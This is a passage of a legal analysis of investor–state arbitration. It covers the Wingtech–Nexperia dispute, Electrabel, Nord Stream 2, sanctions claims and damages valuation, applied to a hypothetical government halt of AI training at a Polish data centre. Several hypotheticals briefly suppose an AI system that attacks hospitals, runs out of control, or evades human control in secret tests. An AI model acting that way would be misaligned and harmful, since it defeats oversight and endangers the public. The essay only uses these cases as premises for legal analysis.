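Wingtech sent the Dutch government a notice of dispute on 15 October 2025 under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. In May 2026 it said it was preparing an arbitration and that the Dutch measures had cost the company and its investors more than US$8 billion. IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) describes only an intention to start proceedings, although its headline is about Wingtech demanding billions from the Netherlands.

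No treaty arbitration by Wingtech was publicly known by mid-November 2026. A history of the dispute that Yicai Global published that month mentioned only court cases. ICSID publishes the cases it registers, but Wingtech could have filed a confidential claim under other arbitration rules.

Wingtech has threatened a treaty claim for US$8 billion and has filed a lawsuit in China for 8 billion yuan, or about US$1.2 billion. The similar figures have added to the confusion.

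Wingtech could bring its claim under the Dutch–Chinese treaty, and *Achmea* would not block it. Without a security exception in the treaty, the Netherlands would have to justify the order in the same way as Sweden.

### State order or court order

Wingtech's main difficulty would be proving that the breach caused its loss. The minister's order was in force for about seven weeks, while the court's measures have lasted for more than a year. The lawyer Onno Hennis told a Dutch newspaper that the Netherlands can therefore argue that the court's measures caused the damage. Techzine reports that he considers an award of the full sum unlikely.

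International law treats a state's courts as part of the state, so a court's involvement would not by itself shield the Netherlands from liability. But arbitrators normally hold a state liable for a judgment only if the proceedings were seriously unfair, known as a denial of justice. Wingtech would find that hard to prove against a Dutch appeal court that heard both sides.

It would be easier for Wingtech to argue that the minister's order led to the court's measures. The court intervened almost immediately after the minister, which supports that argument, but the directors had their own complaint about Zhang and might have gone to court anyway. Documents showing that the ministry and the directors had planned their steps together would strengthen Wingtech's case considerably.

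Some of the losses also had causes other than the Dutch state's actions. The Chinese government banned exports of Nexperia's chips, and Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped supplying wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to its Chinese plant. Wingtech could argue that the minister should have foreseen both events. The Netherlands could reply that it should not have to pay for harm the Chinese government did to a Chinese company.

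Wingtech reported a net loss of more than €1 billion for 2025, but its accounts do not establish how much it actually lost. Part of the reported figure was a one-time accounting loss, which arose because Wingtech no longer controlled Nexperia's foreign subsidiaries and could not include them in its accounts. Wingtech itself says this accounting loss does not reflect its operating performance.

A short AI halt could raise the same problem. Suppose the Polish government stops training at the data centre for six weeks. Minority shareholders then persuade a court to appoint an administrator, who keeps the machines switched off for a year. The American owner could clearly link the first six weeks of losses to the government's order. To recover the later losses, it would have to show that the order caused the court's decision or that the court had acted very unfairly. If the government's order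 alone kept the machines off, the owner would have a much simpler case than Wingtech's.

### Lawsuits and frozen assets

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its management in Dongguan, the southern Chinese city where Nexperia packages many of its chips. Wingtech relied on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets companies sue in Chinese courts over foreign measures they consider discriminatory. Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion* describes the lawsuit as seeking damages from the Netherlands, but other reports name the company and its managers as the defendants. A claim against the Dutch state would raise the issue of state immunity.

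The Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about US$318 million), including shares in four of Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. The freeze is due to last until August 2029, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). It gave Wingtech security for part of its claim within a few months, before the court had ruled on the merits. Treaty arbitrators rarely grant investors comparable security.

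The managers appointed by the Dutch court proposed splitting the company so that Wingtech would keep the Chinese business and outside investors would take a majority of the rest. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech rejected the plan and called the managers' conduct "an expropriation" in a stock exchange filing. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but the quotation shows what Wingtech would probably argue to arbitrators. A forced sale of the European business would give Wingtech a stronger expropriation claim than the temporary loss of its voting rights.

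Both sides took further legal action in November 2026. Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies in the Netherlands, accusing them of breaking internal agreements and building a competing supply chain in China. It estimates its damages at US$2 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court also granted an injunction to protect Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU. The Dongguan court meanwhile barred six defendants from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries.

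In the middle of the month, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw the claims it had filed in China in May and not to enforce the latest Chinese court order. Wingtech could have to pay up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal. As Yicai Global describes them, these measures do not forbid a treaty claim.

Other foreign owners could not easily copy Wingtech's strategy. A Chinese cloud company affected by a German AI halt might use the same Chinese law against a German business partner that had helped carry out the order, but this would put pressure only on a partner with assets in China. American laboratories have no similar American law for challenging a European safety order, and state immunity would normally protect a European government from a damages claim in American courts.

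### Retaliation by the home state

Beijing's export ban had a faster effect than any of the legal proceedings. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of the Nexperia chips that the company packages in Dongguan. The shortage eased after the Dutch and Chinese governments reversed their measures, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

The shortage probably helped persuade the Dutch government to suspend the order, although Karremans called the suspension a gesture of goodwill after constructive talks with China. He suspended the order about five weeks after Wingtech's notice of dispute, when any award was still years away. The suspension is therefore poor evidence that threatening a treaty claim can make a state back down.

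China's retaliation was especially effective because Nexperia depended on a plant in China. A Chinese-owned data centre in Germany that sold computing power to local customers would not give China the same control over an essential product. China could still restrict other exports or act against German companies in China.

The United States can also put pressure on European governments directly. American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, and Washington already restricts their export to China. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules that he considered discriminatory. If Poland ordered an American-owned data centre to halt, he could make the same threat the same day. He could also make it against countries that have no investment treaty with the United States, such as Ireland, Germany and France.

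Retaliation would be less likely if Poland could show the United States convincing evidence of danger and applied the same rule to every developer. The Dutch and Swedish measures reflected distrust of China, so China had little reason to accept them. The United States might cooperate if a runaway system also threatened American hospitals, but it would have less reason to accept a precautionary halt that held back American companies while Chinese developers continued.

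## Orders by the European Commission and who can be sued for them

If Poland halts AI training at an American-owned data centre, the owner can sue Poland under the US–Poland investment treaty. If the European Commission gives the order instead, for example by having a model withdrawn under Article 93 of the AI Act, the owner may have nobody to sue under it. The owner cannot sue the EU, which is not a party to its members' bilateral treaties, and can sue Poland only for Poland's own actions, of which there may be none.

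The EU has signed its own investment agreements with Canada, Singapore and Vietnam, but the provisions for investor claims still await ratification by member states. It has no such agreement with the United States or China. That leaves the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT), whose sunset clause exposes the EU to claims over older energy investments until June 2045.

The owner could still go to the EU's own courts. It would have two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the Commission's decision, and it could ask for a suspension in the meantime. It could also claim damages from the EU, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. Losing the treaty route would matter because treaty arbitrators can award compensation even for a measure that is lawful under EU law.

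### Nord Stream 2's claim against the EU

Nord Stream 2, the Swiss company behind a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, started an ECT claim against the EU on 26 September 2019. Russia's Gazprom owns the company, but Switzerland is a party to the treaty. Earlier that year the EU had extended its gas market rules to pipelines from non-EU countries. Among other things, these rules limit a gas supplier's control over its own pipeline. The company argues that the EU's "sole objective" was to complicate its project, as Simson (2024) reports in *Nord Stream 2 Says EU Pipeline Regs Violate Int'l Law*. PowerShift, a German group that campaigns against investor–state arbitration, puts the claim at €8 billion.

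The EU made the change through a directive, which member states have to write into their own law, so Germany applied the rules to the pipeline. In 2022 the Court of Justice nevertheless held that the directive affected the company directly, because it left Germany no discretion to exempt an unfinished pipeline. That ruling was about access to the EU courts, but it supports the company's choice to sue the EU rather than Germany.

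More than six years after the claim began, the arbitrators have not held their main hearing. They first paused the case for a year and a half because of the company's financial collapse, then suspended it again on 22 October 2025 because of EU sanctions. A July 2025 regulation prohibits transactions connected with the Nord Stream pipelines, and the company feared that its lawyers and witnesses, as well as the arbitrators, might break the law by taking part. The Commission replied that the ban did not affect the arbitration, but that only the Court of Justice could confirm this definitively.

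The arbitrators called the EU's answers "limited and wanting" in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 19* (2026), dated 24 January, and warned both sides that their conduct could affect who pays the costs. No later order is publicly known, and the official case page, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Nord Stream 2 AG v. The European Union*, lists the case as pending without an award.

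An AI company could not bring a claim like this, but the Japanese owner of an older gas plant might be able to if a Commission order against the data centre the plant supplies made the plant worthless.

### Electrabel and the Hungarian power contracts

The best-known ruling on whether a member state is responsible for a Commission decision comes from an ECT claim by Electrabel, a Belgian energy company. Electrabel owned most of Dunamenti, a Hungarian power plant with a long-term contract to sell electricity to the state-owned MVM. The contract guaranteed a minimum volume at a price that covered Dunamenti's costs and was due to run until the end of 2015.

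In June 2008 the Commission decided that this contract and several others like it contained illegal state aid and gave Hungary six months to stop the aid. Hungary's parliament passed a law ending the contracts, and Dunamenti's ended on 31 December 2008. Electrabel had started its arbitration in June 2007 because it expected this. According to IISD's *ICSID tribunal dismisses final claim for compensation* (2016), the Commission intervened to argue that only EU law governed the dispute and that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The tribunal disagreed and took the case.

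The arbitrators in ICSID's *Electrabel S.A. v. Hungary* held in a 2012 decision, attached to the 2015 final award, that Hungary was not liable for what the Commission had required, because a state is responsible only for its own wrongful acts. They thought it would be "absurd" to hold Hungary liable for obeying an authority whose decisions the Energy Charter Treaty recognises as binding on it.

Electrabel replied that the Commission had never ordered Hungary to end the contracts. The operative part of the decision required Hungary only to stop granting the aid that the contracts "contain". The arbitrators read it together with the Commission's 84 pages of reasons and concluded that, without the aid, no workable contract would have remained. They added that even if this reading was wrong, Hungary would not have been liable as long as it had not interpreted the decision irrationally or arbitrarily.

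Hungary also did not have to sue the Commission on Electrabel's behalf. The arbitrators gave Hungary a "modest margin of appreciation" over whether to sue, and noted that a lawsuit would not have suspended the Commission's decision. Electrabel's expropriation claim failed because the arbitrators considered its whole interest in Dunamenti, not just the contract.

#### What Hungary had decided for itself

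The arbitrators treated compensation differently. Ending the contract left Dunamenti with about US$777 million in investment costs that it could no longer expect to recover. Hungary deducted from this the US$660 million of illegal aid that Dunamenti had to repay, and refused to pay the remaining US$117 million or so. EU law did not require Hungary to pay the difference, but would have allowed it to with the Commission's approval. The refusal was therefore Hungary's own decision, and the arbitrators could judge whether it was fair.

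In 2012 the arbitrators provisionally thought that leaving US$117 million unpaid was not necessarily unfair, but that refusing to pay a much larger sum probably would be. Three years later they unanimously dismissed this last claim, as Mathison (2015) reports in *Electrabel SA v Hungary*. Hungary paid Electrabel nothing, but the case shows that a Commission decision does not protect a state from claims over how it chooses to carry out that decision.

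The law firm King & Spalding concluded that investors may no longer get compensation when EU law requires the change that harms them. It also asked whether Electrabel should have sued the EU as well. In 2023 the oil refiner Klesch brought separate claims against Germany, Denmark and the EU over a windfall tax that an EU regulation had introduced.

### A Commission order and a national power cut

Suppose the Commission orders an American laboratory to withdraw a model that runs at the Polish data centre. The laboratory complies, and the centre's owner loses its main customer. No Polish authority has acted, so the owner has no ordinary claim against Poland.

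The owner could argue that Poland helped to give the European Commission this power. Under articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2011, a state is responsible if it evades its obligations by getting an international organisation to do what the state may not do. A vote for the AI Act in the EU's Council would hardly be enough. The owner would need something like a letter in which Polish ministers asked the European Commission to act so that Poland could avoid a treaty claim.

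If the laboratory refuses to comply and a Polish agency cuts the data centre's power to enforce the order, the owner can sue Poland over the power cut, because the agency belongs to the Polish state. Poland would cite *Electrabel* and argue that it had no choice.

This defence would have two weaknesses. Withdrawing one model does not normally require switching off a whole building. If the Commission's decision left the method to Poland, the loss of the centre's other customers would result from Poland's choice. Poland would do better to have the Commission specify the power cut in its decision, or to disconnect only the machines that run the model.

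The other weakness is that *Electrabel* relied on the wording of the ECT. The EU was a party to that treaty, which acknowledges that the EU can bind its members. In its 1990 treaty with Poland, the United States did not accept that a Commission decision could excuse Poland from its promises. Poland should therefore rely first on the treaty's security exception, which may cover security interests that derive from EU membership.

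The same question could arise if the laboratory ignored a Commission fine, because national courts would have to enforce it against the laboratory's local assets under Article 299 TFEU. A court that simply collects the amount the Commission set has made no real choice, so *Electrabel* would help the state more here than with the power cut.

### Schreuer's opinion on the Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let it list certain foreign technology suppliers as high-risk. Telecoms operators would have to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, and national authorities would enforce the rules with penalties. The law professor Christoph Schreuer concludes in *European Legislation and Obligations under Public International Law* (2026) that the act would not release member states from their investment treaties with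 China.

The law firm Gaillard Banifatemi Shelbaya Disputes commissioned Schreuer's opinion. Neither Schreuer nor EU Reporter's *EU Cybersecurity Act could expose member states to costly investment treaty claims* names a client. Schreuer states that he has no personal interest in the matter, and he co-wrote one of the field's standard textbooks. But the firm chose the question, and the opinion would be useful to Chinese suppliers opposing the act.

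He reaches his conclusion in two ways. If EU law counts as domestic law, the Vienna Convention bars a state from using it to excuse a treaty breach. If it counts as international law, it is still an agreement that China never joined, so it cannot reduce China's rights. If EU law and the investment treaty conflict, the state remains bound by both and may have to choose which one to break.

In Schreuer's view, a member state would not be responsible just because the Commission listed a supplier, but it might be if it enforced the listing. The same distinction applies to the model withdrawal and the power cut. Leaving the treaties would not quickly protect states from claims, because most of the treaties' sunset clauses run for 10 to 20 years, and Italy's for five.

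#### Arguments against the opinion

The obvious objection is *Electrabel*, in which the tribunal ruled that Hungary was not responsible for obeying the Commission. Schreuer cites the decision on the nature of EU law but does not discuss this ruling. He could answer that China's treaties, unlike the ECT, do not recognise the Commission's authority. I think this answer makes *Electrabel* a weak defence against a Chinese investor.

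Hungary also relied on an article by Frank Hoffmeister, who argued that the EU would normally be liable when a member state's authorities simply carry out EU law. Hoffmeister was one of the Commission's lawyers in *Electrabel*, and he was writing about the ECT, under which investors can sue the EU. If arbitrators applied his view to China's treaties, they would hold the EU liable, but a Chinese investor could not sue the EU under those treaties. Arbitrators would probably be reluctant to leave the investor with no one to sue.

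A better objection is that the opinion deals with the consequences of a breach without showing that there would be one. A member state could use the same defences as Sweden in the Huawei case, and a Chinese company that only exports components to Europe might not have an investment there.

Schreuer may also overstate how many states are exposed to claims. He writes that all of China's treaties with member states provide for investor–state arbitration, though some allow it only for disputes over expropriation. Gáspár-Szilágyi found that four of the treaties provide no such arbitration.

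The opinion contains a warning for Finland, which by Schreuer's count is the only member state whose treaty with China protects essential security interests. The clause applies in war, armed conflict or another "emergency in international relations". An accident in a Finnish data centre might not qualify, even if it threatened the whole country.

### Who pays when EU law required the measure

A member state that lost a case because it had obeyed the Commission would probably want the EU to reimburse it. Regulation 912/2014 divides such costs between the two, but only for claims by non-EU investors under agreements to which the EU is a party, such as the ECT or, eventually, the agreement with Canada.

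Under this regulation, member states pay for their own measures, and the EU pays for the acts of its institutions and for any measure that EU law required a state to take. In the latter case, the Commission can take over the defence. However, a state that was correcting its own earlier breach of EU law has to pay, unless EU law had required the earlier act too. If a Japanese company had owned Dunamenti and won a claim under today's rules, Hungary would have had to pay, because it was removing aid that it should not have granted.

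Suppose a Canadian company owned the Polish data centre and could use the EU's agreement with Canada. If Poland cut the power because the Commission had ordered it to, the EU would pay the award. If the owner were American and used the 1990 treaty, the regulation would not apply and Poland would have to pay the whole award, even if the order was meant to protect all 27 member states.

### Claims by sanctioned investors

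The EU's sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine have created the same problem on a larger scale. The EU adopts the sanctions, but the owners of frozen assets sue member states, because those states have the treaties with Russia. By late 2025, PowerShift had counted 24 known cases challenging sanctions, more than half of them against Ukraine.

The Russian billionaire Mikhail Fridman is claiming US$16 billion from Luxembourg for freezing his assets, about twice the value of what he holds there. Belaruskali, a Belarusian state-owned potash producer, is claiming US$12 billion from Lithuania over the end of a transport contract. Four Russian investors whose assets are frozen at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, sent Belgium notices of dispute in September 2025. The cases were still at an early stage.

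Luxembourg will probably argue that it only did what EU law required. If the arbitrators rule on that defence, a government would learn more from their award than from *Electrabel* about enforcing a Commission order against an AI company, because Luxembourg's treaty with Russia is bilateral.

#### The rules of July 2025

The EU acted before the awards were issued. According to PowerShift, its sanctions package of July 2025 forbids recognising or enforcing in the EU any award from a tribunal seated outside it, including ICSID awards, if the award could benefit sanctioned investors or undermine the sanctions. Member states must raise every available objection to such an award, and they may seek to recover their losses and legal costs from the investor. Switzerland has since adopted similar restrictions.

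A future EU law on AI emergencies could contain a clause like this, forbidding courts in the EU to enforce any award over a halt. The clause would be harder to defend than the sanctions rules, because those target people and companies that the EU links to a war, while an AI developer might have obeyed every law until the day of the halt. The EU courts would have to consider the developer's rights to property and to an effective remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

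The clause would also work better in some member states than in others. Article 351 TFEU protects Poland's treaty with the United States, which predates its EU membership, so an American owner could argue that the clause cannot stop Poland from paying. A Chinese owner could not use that argument against Germany or France, which signed their treaties with China long after founding the Community.

#### What such a clause could not stop

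A clause in EU law would not stop the arbitration. PowerShift reports that the three sanctions cases against member states that had tribunals in place by late 2025 were seated in London, Geneva and Hong Kong, all outside the EU. Courts in London or Washington would not have to follow the clause either, so an AI company with an award against Germany could still try to collect there.

The right to recover losses from the investor might have more effect. It is of little use against a sanctioned investor with no assets in the EU, but a large AI developer usually has subsidiaries, customers and bank accounts there. If Germany could recover in Frankfurt whatever the company had collected in London, the company would gain nothing by enforcing the award unless it was prepared to leave the European market.

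The recovery would probably start a second dispute, because arbitrators could treat it as a new breach of the treaty. The investor's home state could also bring a case. Schreuer points out that all of China's treaties with EU members provide for arbitration between the two governments, so China could sue Germany directly for refusing to honour an award.

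## How much a state could have to pay

If Poland lost a case over a permanent halt at the hypothetical data centre, it might have to pay about €2.9 billion. For a 12-month halt, the sum would be nearer €600 million. Each side's experts would dispute the assumptions behind these figures, and the law gives arbitrators a lot of freedom to decide which assumptions to accept.

### Full reparation

The *Chorzów Factory* rule of full reparation comes from a case Poland lost after it took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia in 1922. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1928 that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". UNCTAD's *Compensation and Damages in Investor-State Dispute Settlement Proceedings* (2024) stresses that the state owes compensation only for losses with a direct and certain link to the breach.

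This limit could help a government that had good reasons to halt training but did so unfairly. Suppose Poland refused to hear the owner before issuing the order. The owner would have to show that a hearing would probably have changed the decision, because otherwise the unfairness would have caused it very little loss. In *Bilcon v Canada*, American investors lost a quarry project after an unfair environmental review and claimed more than US$400 million. The tribunal awarded US$7 million in 2019 because they had not proved that a fair review would have approved the quarry. Poland might not get the same result, because UNCTAD finds that many tribunals start from the investment's full market value whichever promise the state broke.

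### Three ways to value a data centre

Market methods estimate the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. The best evidence is a recent sale of the same business or the price of its shares. If neither is available, experts look at sales of similar data centres and adjust for differences.

Asset methods add up the value of what the owner has. One version uses the value in the company's accounts, another uses the cost of replacing the assets, and a third uses the money the owner spent, known as sunk cost.

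Income methods estimate what the business would have earned. The most common is discounted cash flow, in which experts forecast each year's income minus costs and then convert each amount to its value today, which is lower because money due later is worth less and may never arrive. At a discount rate of 10%, €800 million due in one year is worth €727 million today, and the same sum due in ten years is worth €308 million.

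Investors with profitable plans usually prefer discounted cash flow because it can give them far more than they spent, as it did in the Rockhopper award, which was later annulled. UNCTAD is critical of the method and cites the International Law Commission's warning about its "inherently speculative elements". Small changes in the forecast or the discount rate can change the result by billions.

### Forecasts for young businesses

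Tribunals have often refused to value a business from forecasts when it has no record of profit. In *Metalclad*, the company's landfill in Mexico had never opened, so the tribunal awarded roughly what the company had invested, about US$16.7 million. The *Tecmed* tribunal also rejected a discounted cash flow calculation, partly because the owner had operated its landfill for only a couple of years.

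Other tribunals have been more generous. Tethyan Copper won more than US$4 billion from Pakistan over a mine that never got beyond the planning stage. UNCTAD notes that key tax and royalty terms were still under negotiation, yet the arbitrators based the award on estimated future income.

A data centre that has rented out its machines for three years has the kind of record that tribunals want. If it opened only a month before the halt, a signed ten-year lease could partly make up for the missing record. The lease would be weaker evidence if the tenant lost money every year, because such a tenant might not have lasted ten years. An AI laboratory that had never made a profit would have the hardest time persuading arbitrators to accept its forecasts, even if investors had accepted them.

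If the arbitrators rejected the forecasts for the Polish data centre, they might base the award on sunk cost instead. Suppose the owner had spent €3.5 billion and could still recover €2 billion from the site. The award would then be €1.5 billion, about half of what the forecasts would give.

### Interest and legal costs

Interest usually runs from the date of the breach until the state pays, and most tribunals compound it. UNCTAD compares two 2023 awards that show how much the rate matters. Spain had to pay about 1.3% simple interest in one case, which added 12% to the award over almost nine years. Tanzania had to pay 10.25% compounded, which added 72% in about five and a half years.

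Interest makes a slow case expensive for a state that loses. At 5% compounded for five years, it would add about €800 million to an award of €2.9 billion, and about €166 million to one of €600 million.

Legal costs matter much less than the award. Philip Morris and Ascent each had to pay only a few million towards the winning state's expenses. Even if the Polish case cost €20 million, that would be under 1% of the larger award. That sum would matter more in a small claim, or to a government that won but had to bear its own costs.

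### How often investors win, and how much

Investors have won compensation in 29% of concluded treaty cases, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). States won 38%, and the parties settled 17%. Investors dropped most of the rest, and in 3% the tribunal found a breach but awarded no money. Investors won compensation in about 41% of the cases that were neither settled nor dropped.

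Investors' success rate varies a lot from year to year. ICSID reports that 53% of its tribunals' awards in 2025 upheld claims at least in part. HSF Kramer puts the rate at 37% for the year to June 2026, down from 57% the year before. In the year to June 2026, 70% of decided cases ended without damages, compared with 55% over ICSID's whole history. Tribunals decide only a few dozen cases a year, so these figures are weak evidence that arbitrators have become stricter.

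Winning investors usually get much less than they ask for. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) puts the average at about 25% of the claim. Between 2015 and 2024 the average award was US$234 million, but the median was US$40 million, because a few very large awards raised the average. Enyo Law's *What ICSID 2025 statistics mean for investors and states* reports that 21% of successful investors received more than three quarters of their claim, and another 21% received less than a tenth.

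The largest awards on record, a combined US$50 billion, went to three shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion over the same facts, so the amount depended heavily on which tribunal decided the case. ConocoPhillips won about US$8 billion from Venezuela, which had expropriated its oil projects. Only about one in twenty successful investors has won more than US$1 billion.

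AI cases could involve larger sums than the typical treaty case because the projects are larger. UNCTAD attributes most of the growth in foreign direct investment in 2025 to a small number of megaprojects, particularly AI infrastructure.

A national halt could also produce many claims at once. Spain faced 51 arbitrations over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies. UNCTAD reports that by the end of 2023, tribunals had awarded investors about US$1.7 billion in 27 of them. Spain could have afforded most of those awards individually. If Poland halted training at every large data centre, its finance ministry would have to add up the possible claims of every foreign owner with a usable treaty.

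### Why a laboratory's worldwide valuation is not the measure

Suppose an American laboratory worth €500 billion has a small research subsidiary in Warsaw. Poland halts the subsidiary's work, and the laboratory's value falls by 5%, or €25 billion. The laboratory could not simply claim €25 billion, because its valuation reflects the profits investors expect from customers worldwide, while the treaty protects its investment in Poland.

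The arbitrators would ask what the Polish subsidiary was worth before and after the halt. If a buyer would have paid €1 billion for it before and €300 million after, the loss is €700 million. Part of the €25 billion might reflect a fear that other countries would copy Poland, and Poland does not owe compensation for what other governments might do. Arbitrators would have to assess Wingtech's US$8 billion figure for Nexperia in the same way.

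The laboratory's lawyers have one helpful precedent, *Cargill v Mexico* (2009). Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup, which hurt the Mexican distribution business of the American company Cargill. The tribunal compensated Cargill for that business's losses and also for the syrup it could no longer sell to the business from the United States, because the two operations were so closely linked. The tribunal in *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico*, a parallel case over the same tax, refused to include such lost exports. A laboratory might argue by analogy that its Warsaw team was essential to a model it sold everywhere. It would have to prove how much later or worse the model was because of the halt, which is much harder than measuring lost syrup sales.

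### The Polish example in figures

These figures are invented. The American-owned data centre was earning €800 million a year in net operating cash flow and would have done so for another ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth about €4.9 billion on the day of the halt. After a permanent ban on AI training, the owner can still get €2 billion by selling the machines or using the site for other work. The loss is therefore about €2.9 billion.

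At a discount rate of 15%, the income is worth only €4.0 billion and the loss falls to about €2.0 billion. Poland's expert would argue for the higher rate because AI is a risky business. The owner's expert would answer that a data centre with a long lease is closer in risk to a warehouse than to a start-up.

If the owner earns €200 million from permitted work during a 12-month halt, it loses the remaining €600 million of that year's income. Poland might object that the income was only postponed. If all ten years of income started a year later, the owner would lose about €450 million, or about €250 million after subtracting what it earned from permitted work. The owner would reply that its chips kept ageing during the halt, so it could not make up the lost year at the end.

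A government deciding whether to order a halt would also want to know how likely it is to pay. If there is a 60% chance that the arbitrators have jurisdiction and, when they do, a 40% chance that the owner wins on the merits, the owner's overall chance of winning is 24%. The expected award is then about €700 million for the permanent halt and €144 million for the temporary one, before interest and costs. These figures are averages. For the permanent halt, Poland would have a 76% chance of paying nothing and a 24% chance of paying €2.9 billion.

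Investors have won compensation in 41% of decided cases, well above the 24% assumed here. Poland's defence that it faced a real emergency would be stronger than most, but a 60% chance of establishing jurisdiction looks low when an American company directly owns a Polish data centre. But the calculation also assumes that a winning owner recovers its whole loss. If the owner claimed €4.9 billion, ignoring the value left in the site, and received the average 25% of that, the award would be €1.2 billion. With a 41% chance of winning, the expected award would be about €500 million.

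### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time for the permanent halt.

| Change | Award if the owner wins | Expected award |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2.9 billion | €700 million |
| Discount rate of 15% | €2.0 billion | €484 million |
| Income lasts five years, not ten | €1.0 billion | €248 million |
| Owner must spend €2 billion on new chips after five years | €1.7 billion | €402 million |
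| Resale or other use brings €1 billion, not €2 billion | €3.9 billion | €940 million |
| 10% chance on the merits | €2.9 billion | €175 million |
| 80% chance on the merits | €2.9 billion | €1.4 billion |

The investor's chance of winning on the merits affects the expected award most. That chance could plausibly be 10% if Poland had strong evidence of danger and treated every developer alike, and 80% if it had spared a Polish rival without a good reason, which would make the expected award eight times as high. Poland controls much of this through the evidence it has and how it designs the order.

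If the owner wins, the award would depend most on how long the income would have lasted. Ten years is generous for a business whose chips may be competitive for only about five. The €800 million also leaves out capital spending. Poland would insist on deducting the cost of new chips, as a careful valuation would, so €2.9 billion is probably too high unless the tenant had agreed to buy them.

### If the investor's own system caused the emergency

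An investor's own fault can reduce its compensation. Article 39 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires arbitrators to take into account any "wilful or negligent action or omission" by the investor that contributed to its injury. The article gives no formula for the reduction, so the arbitrators choose a percentage.

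The Yukos arbitrators deducted 25% because the company had abused Russia's low-tax regions, which left the US$50 billion. In *MTD v Chile* (2004), a Malaysian developer had bought land for a new town that the zoning rules did not allow. Chile had approved the investment and was liable, but the tribunal halved the damages because the developer had not properly checked the rules.

If the American owner ran the AI system itself, skipped a safety test and lost control of it, a 50% deduction would cut the award for a permanent ban to about €1.5 billion. But if the system was really attacking hospitals, Poland would probably win the whole case with its police powers or security defence. The deduction matters mainly where Poland went too far, for example by making the ban permanent after engineers had removed the system.

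The owner could then reply that its mistake caused the emergency but did not make the halt last longer than necessary. If two months would have been enough, Poland alone chose to make the halt permanent. It could add that Article 39 requires intent or negligence, so causing an accident is not enough if the owner followed every safety rule and the best practice of the time. Poland would answer that a developer knows its own system better than any regulator and can be negligent even where the law requires no test.

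An owner that only rented out the building has a better reply, because the fault was its tenant's. Poland would need to show that the owner knew of the problem, for example by showing that it had seen alarms and kept the machines running to protect its rent.

### Failure to mitigate

An investor cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided, although it breaks no law by failing to avoid them. The example already assumes that the owner takes some steps to limit its loss, by selling machines after the permanent halt and taking other work during the temporary one.

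If Poland could show that the owner turned away cloud customers worth another €150 million during the 12 months, the award would fall from €600 million to €450 million. The owner could answer that it needed months to find customers and adapt its machines, or that new customers wanted five-year contracts, which would have left no room for the old tenant when the halt ended. It could also argue that American export controls stopped it from selling the chips to the highest bidder. The owner could also claim the reasonable costs of trying to reduce its losses, even if it failed.

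A vague order would weaken Poland's argument. If the government banned "advanced AI work" without defining the term, the owner could say it left the machines idle for fear of a fine. Poland could prevent this dispute by listing the permitted uses and answering the owner's questions quickly.

### What an informed buyer would have paid

Under the US–Poland treaty, compensation for expropriation is the investment's fair market value before news of the halt. Fair market value is what a buyer who knew the relevant facts would pay. If the danger already existed and the price did not reflect it, Poland could argue that the price was higher than the fair market value.

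Suppose the tenant had secret test results showing that its model evaded human control. A buyer who knew this might have paid 20% less for the data centre, about €3.9 billion instead of €4.9 billion. The site's remaining value would still be €2 billion, so the owner's loss would fall by a third, to about €1.9 billion.

The owner could reply that a tenant's secret tests could not have affected the market price, because an ordinary buyer would never have seen them. If the danger was public, the owner could point to buyers who had read the warnings and still paid high prices for data centres. Those prices would already reflect the risk, so a further deduction would count it twice.

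The owner's better argument is that a buyer might pay less because it expects a government to shut the site down, and deducting for that risk would let Poland benefit from the threat of the same measure for which it owes compensation. Tribunals have disagreed about whether a valuation should include the risk of expropriation. But a buyer might also pay less because it fears an accident, lawsuits from victims or the loss of the tenant, and those risks would reduce the site's value even if no government ever acted. Poland would therefore need an expert who could separate the two kinds of risk. The expert would also have to avoid counting the same risk twice, once in the forecast income and again in the discount rate.

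## Whether the risk of claims delays public measures, and how states can reduce it

A government that expects to pay hundreds of millions of euros might delay an AI halt, weaken it or never order it. This effect, known as regulatory chill, has slowed rules on cigarette packaging, and several governments have admitted that it influenced their plans to phase out fossil fuels. But studies covering many countries give mixed results, and fear of a claim would probably matter little in an obvious emergency. States can reduce the risk in advance, most quickly by asking for waivers of such claims in the permits and subsidies that AI companies want.

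### Cigarette packaging

In 2013 New Zealand's government planned to require plain cigarette packs, but said it would have to manage the risk of legal challenges like the one Australia was facing. It passed the law in September 2016, nine months after Australia had defeated Philip Morris. *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?* (Berge and Berger, 2019) lists seven other countries, including Norway and Chile, where researchers have described a similar effect.

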